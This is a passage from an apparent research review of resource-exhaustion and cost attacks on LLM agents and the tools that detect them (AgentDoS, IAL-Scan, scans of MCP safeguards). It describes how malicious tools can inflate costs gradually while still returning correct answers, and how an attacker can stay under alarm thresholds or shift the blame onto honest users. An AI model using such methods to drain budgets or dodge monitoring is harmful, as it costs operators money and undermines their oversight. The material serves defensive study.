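Khan gives the time from public report to repair for several faults, often only a day or two. These times don't measure how long an overrun goes unnoticed, because they start only after a user has seen the problem and written it up. They also cover only the faults that someone repaired. The labels mark 27 reports as fixed bugs and 55 as unfixed ones, and one unfixed fault had been open for more than 13 months.

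Khan found no case in which anyone prevented an overrun before a user had paid for it. This is expected in a catalogue of overruns, because users have little reason to report a loop that a spending limit stopped after ten cents. The catalogue therefore can't show how often existing safeguards work.

### Accidents as true alarms

The earlier estimates of how many alarms would be real counted only attacks. An operator would also want to know about a retry loop that is accidentally wasting money, and counting such cases makes a cost monitor look considerably better.

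Suppose one session in 10,000 is under attack and one in 1,000 runs away by accident. In 10,000 sessions, a monitor that catches both and wrongly flags 0.19% of the other sessions, as Zhang and colleagues' growth rule did, would raise 11 true alarms and about 19 false ones. About 37% of its alarms would be worth acting on. If only attacks were worth acting on, that share would be about 3%. The accident rate is an assumption because the catalogue doesn't report one.

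The right response depends on whether the excess consumption was deliberate or accidental. An operator should remove a malicious tool, but removing a benign tool that exposed a fault in the host's own retry code would leave the fault in place. Usage figures alone won't distinguish the two cases, so someone has to read the session's log to find out what made the agent continue.

### Searching agents for exhaustible memory and storage

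*Autonomy Comes with Costs* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentDoS, a program that looks for ways a user's requests could exhaust the memory or disk space of the computer an agent runs on. It does not measure tokens or model fees. Some of the flaws it finds take many small requests to exploit, so they are relevant to gradual attacks.

AgentDoS first reads the agent's code to find every place where the agent stores data and to determine whether the agent deletes that data after one exchange, at the end of the session, or never. It excludes places that users can't influence or where the code already limits the size. It then tests the remaining places by fuzzing a running copy of the agent. A language model writes requests meant to reach each place, and AgentDoS sends them, measures the memory or disk space they use, and revises them until the agent stops responding or time runs out.

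Luo and colleagues tested 20 popular open-source agents and found 36 previously unknown flaws in 16 of them. By the time of publication, 15 of the flaws had received CVE numbers, the identifiers in a public register of security flaws. The search took about six hours and $44 in model fees per agent, so a developer could repeat it before a major release.

One of the flaws closely resembles the problem with per-step safeguards. The agent limited the time for each download and the number of turns in each session, but it kept the downloaded files after the session ended, so the disk filled up even though every download and session stayed within its limit. An older testing program, AgentFuzz, found only three of the flaws. Luo and colleagues attribute five of its misses to the fact that it sent each request in a new session, because those flaws appear only when data builds up within one session.

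All 36 of AgentDoS's reports were correct. The test almost guarantees this, since AgentDoS reports a flaw only after the agent has stopped responding. But Luo and colleagues gave each agent only the minimum hardware it needed, often 4 GB of memory and 10 GB of disk space. On a larger server, the same flaws would take longer to exploit, giving an operator more time to notice.

The share of flaws that AgentDoS found is much less certain. Luo and colleagues report 94.7%, or 36 of 38. They found the other two by checking 103 places that AgentDoS had not flagged, a random sample of about 5%. If the rest resemble the sample, the roughly 2,000 unflagged places include about 39 exploitable ones, and AgentDoS found about half of the total. Because the sample contained only two misses, the true share could be anywhere from about 20% to 90%. Several places may also belong to the same flaw, which would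 raise the share.

### Searching code for endless loops

The retry loops in Khan's catalogue are examples of a fault that *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls an infinite agentic loop. An agent with this fault can keep calling a model or a tool because no effective limit applies to the repeating part of the program. An attacker could exploit the fault through an ordinary request or document, but it can also occur without an attacker. For example, when the model returns an empty output, a sample assistant published by NVIDIA adds a corrective message and calls the model again, with no limit on attempts, so the input grows each time.

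Popular toolkits for building agents include limits on turns or iterations, but Hou and colleagues explain that developers leave them out, switch them off or put them in the wrong place. If an agent is limited to ten turns but the surrounding program restarts it whenever a quality check fails, the limit doesn't stop the restarts.

Their program, IAL-Scan, reads an agent's code without running it:

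1. It translates the code into a common description of model calls, tool calls, stored messages and limits, so that agents built with eight different toolkits can be analysed in the same way.
2. It draws a graph of which of these can lead to which, including links that the toolkit creates behind the scenes.
3. It looks for cycles in the graph that include a costly step or make the stored text grow.
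4. It checks whether a limit applies to the whole cycle. An exit that depends on the model's own output doesn't count.
5. A language model, GPT-5.5, reviews the remaining candidates and removes those that look harmless.

Hou and colleagues applied it to 6,549 public agent projects. The first four steps produced 340 candidates, and the model cut these to 74. Two of the researchers then read the code for each and confirmed 68 in 47 projects, for a precision of 91.9%. The six false alarms were real loops with a limit that the program did not detect, such as a toolkit's default setting.

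"Confirmed" means less here than it does for AgentDoS. The reviewers found a costly loop with no strong limit in the code, but they did not run the agents to see whether the loop would continue. A model may nearly always produce a usable answer on the second attempt, which would end the loop. The 65 findings that the study lists as able to exhaust a budget are therefore possible losses, whereas most of Khan's cases began with a user reporting a problem.

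To estimate what IAL-Scan had missed, Hou and colleagues searched the 264 projects that contained its candidates in two other ways. They ran the programming agent Codex, and they sent files to GPT-5.5 one at a time. These methods flagged 239 further places, and the reviewers confirmed seven more loops among them, so IAL-Scan had found at most 91% of the loops (68 of 75). The real share is probably lower, because the single-file method read only 12,958 of 34,634 files and Codex ran out of time or failed in 75 projects. Nobody checked the other 6,285 projects for missed loops.

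The results also varied between runs because the language model judged some of the same 340 candidates differently. The first run found 68 of the confirmed loops, the second 64 and the third 60. The list of confirmed loops came from the first run, so the later runs could not have found more. Developers who use such a program would benefit from running it several times and combining the results.

### What these searches can and cannot detect

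The precision of AgentDoS or IAL-Scan is not comparable to a session monitor's false-positive rate. A developer runs a code search once for each version of an agent, and a false alarm wastes some reading time, whereas a monitor checks every session and a false alarm may interrupt a user. A code search also cannot detect an attack in progress, even if it is perfectly accurate.

Removing an endless loop limits the worst case, but a gradual attack can still work within the new limit. Hou and colleagues assume that an agent's tools are trustworthy, and they exclude agents that keep working without progress unless the fault is visible in the code. An agent limited to ten tool calls would pass their test, yet Zhou and colleagues' main attack needed only about six, so the agent could stop on time and still produce a bill a hundred times too high.

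Such searches are most useful for making later monitoring easier. Once every loop has a limit, the operator knows the longest possible session and can set spending limits and alarm thresholds accordingly.

### Safeguards in public MCP software

Zhang and colleagues counted safeguards instead of flaws. They scanned 3,830 public repositories that contain MCP servers or the software that carries messages to and from them. They looked for signs of the four kinds of safeguard that their own system uses: limits on input size, input growth, tool calls and spending. Only 71 repositories (1.9%) contained any such sign, and none had signs of all four. They checked some of the classifications by hand, including repositories where the scan had found nothing.

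The figure understates how well agents are protected, because the host is responsible for tracking a session's total cost. A tool server can shorten its own results or refuse excess requests, but it usually can't know what the session has cost. Most servers would therefore lack these safeguards even if every host had them, and a malicious server can't be expected to include protection against itself.

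This kind of scan also misses protections outside the scanned code. An operator may have set a monthly spending limit with the provider, placed a gateway between the agent and the model, or written the limits in a private configuration file. Conversely, a safeguard that appears in the code may be switched off in use, or its limit may be set too high to matter.

Hou and colleagues confirmed a missing limit in 0.7% of the agent projects they searched. That figure may understate the risk, because it excludes flaws that their program missed and loops with any effective limit, however generous. Zhang and colleagues found a safeguard in only 1.9% of the MCP repositories, but this is less alarming than it looks because most of those repositories contain software that is not responsible for the session's budget. A more informative survey would examine the hosts, record their default limits, and test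 whether those limits stop a session.

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of common software risks, included "unbounded consumption" in its 2025 list for LLM applications. Its recommendations include rate limits, user quotas, timeouts, and monitoring for unusual resource use. A rate limit on users' requests would do little against a gradual attack, in which one ordinary request leads to many model calls. Quotas and monitoring are more promising if they cover everything the agent does in response to the request.

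### Why attacks might go unreported

This evidence does not establish that criminals are using gradual attacks against working agents. The vulnerability searches show that opportunities exist, and all eight causes in Khan's catalogue are faults or missing features in software. The catalogue is also a poor source for finding attacks, because it includes a case only if someone notices the cost, blames the software and reports it publicly. If an agent kept calling a malicious tool, its user might well report a retry loop, and the maintainers might add a limit without examining the tool.

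A task-correct attack is even less likely to reach a public record. The user gets the right answer, and the company that pays the bill may see only a daily total. Suppose a service normally spends $200 a day on 10,000 sessions, an average of two cents each. An attack that adds ten cents to 100 of those sessions raises the bill by $10, or 5%, and a few long but legitimate tasks could do the same. A company that does discover the attack may prefer to remove the tool quietly, since it has lost little money and would gain little from telling its customers.

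An attacker may also shift the blame to an honest user. Luo and colleagues describe how an attacker could use up most of an agent's memory or storage and stop just below the limit, so that the next honest user exceeds it and appears to have caused the failure. An operator could also blame the wrong user for exhausting a shared token allowance if it recorded only the last session. Luo and colleagues add that the attacker's requests contain nothing openly malicious, because downloading a file to summarize it is ordinary work for an agent. An investigator who read only the last session before the failure would find no sign of an attack.
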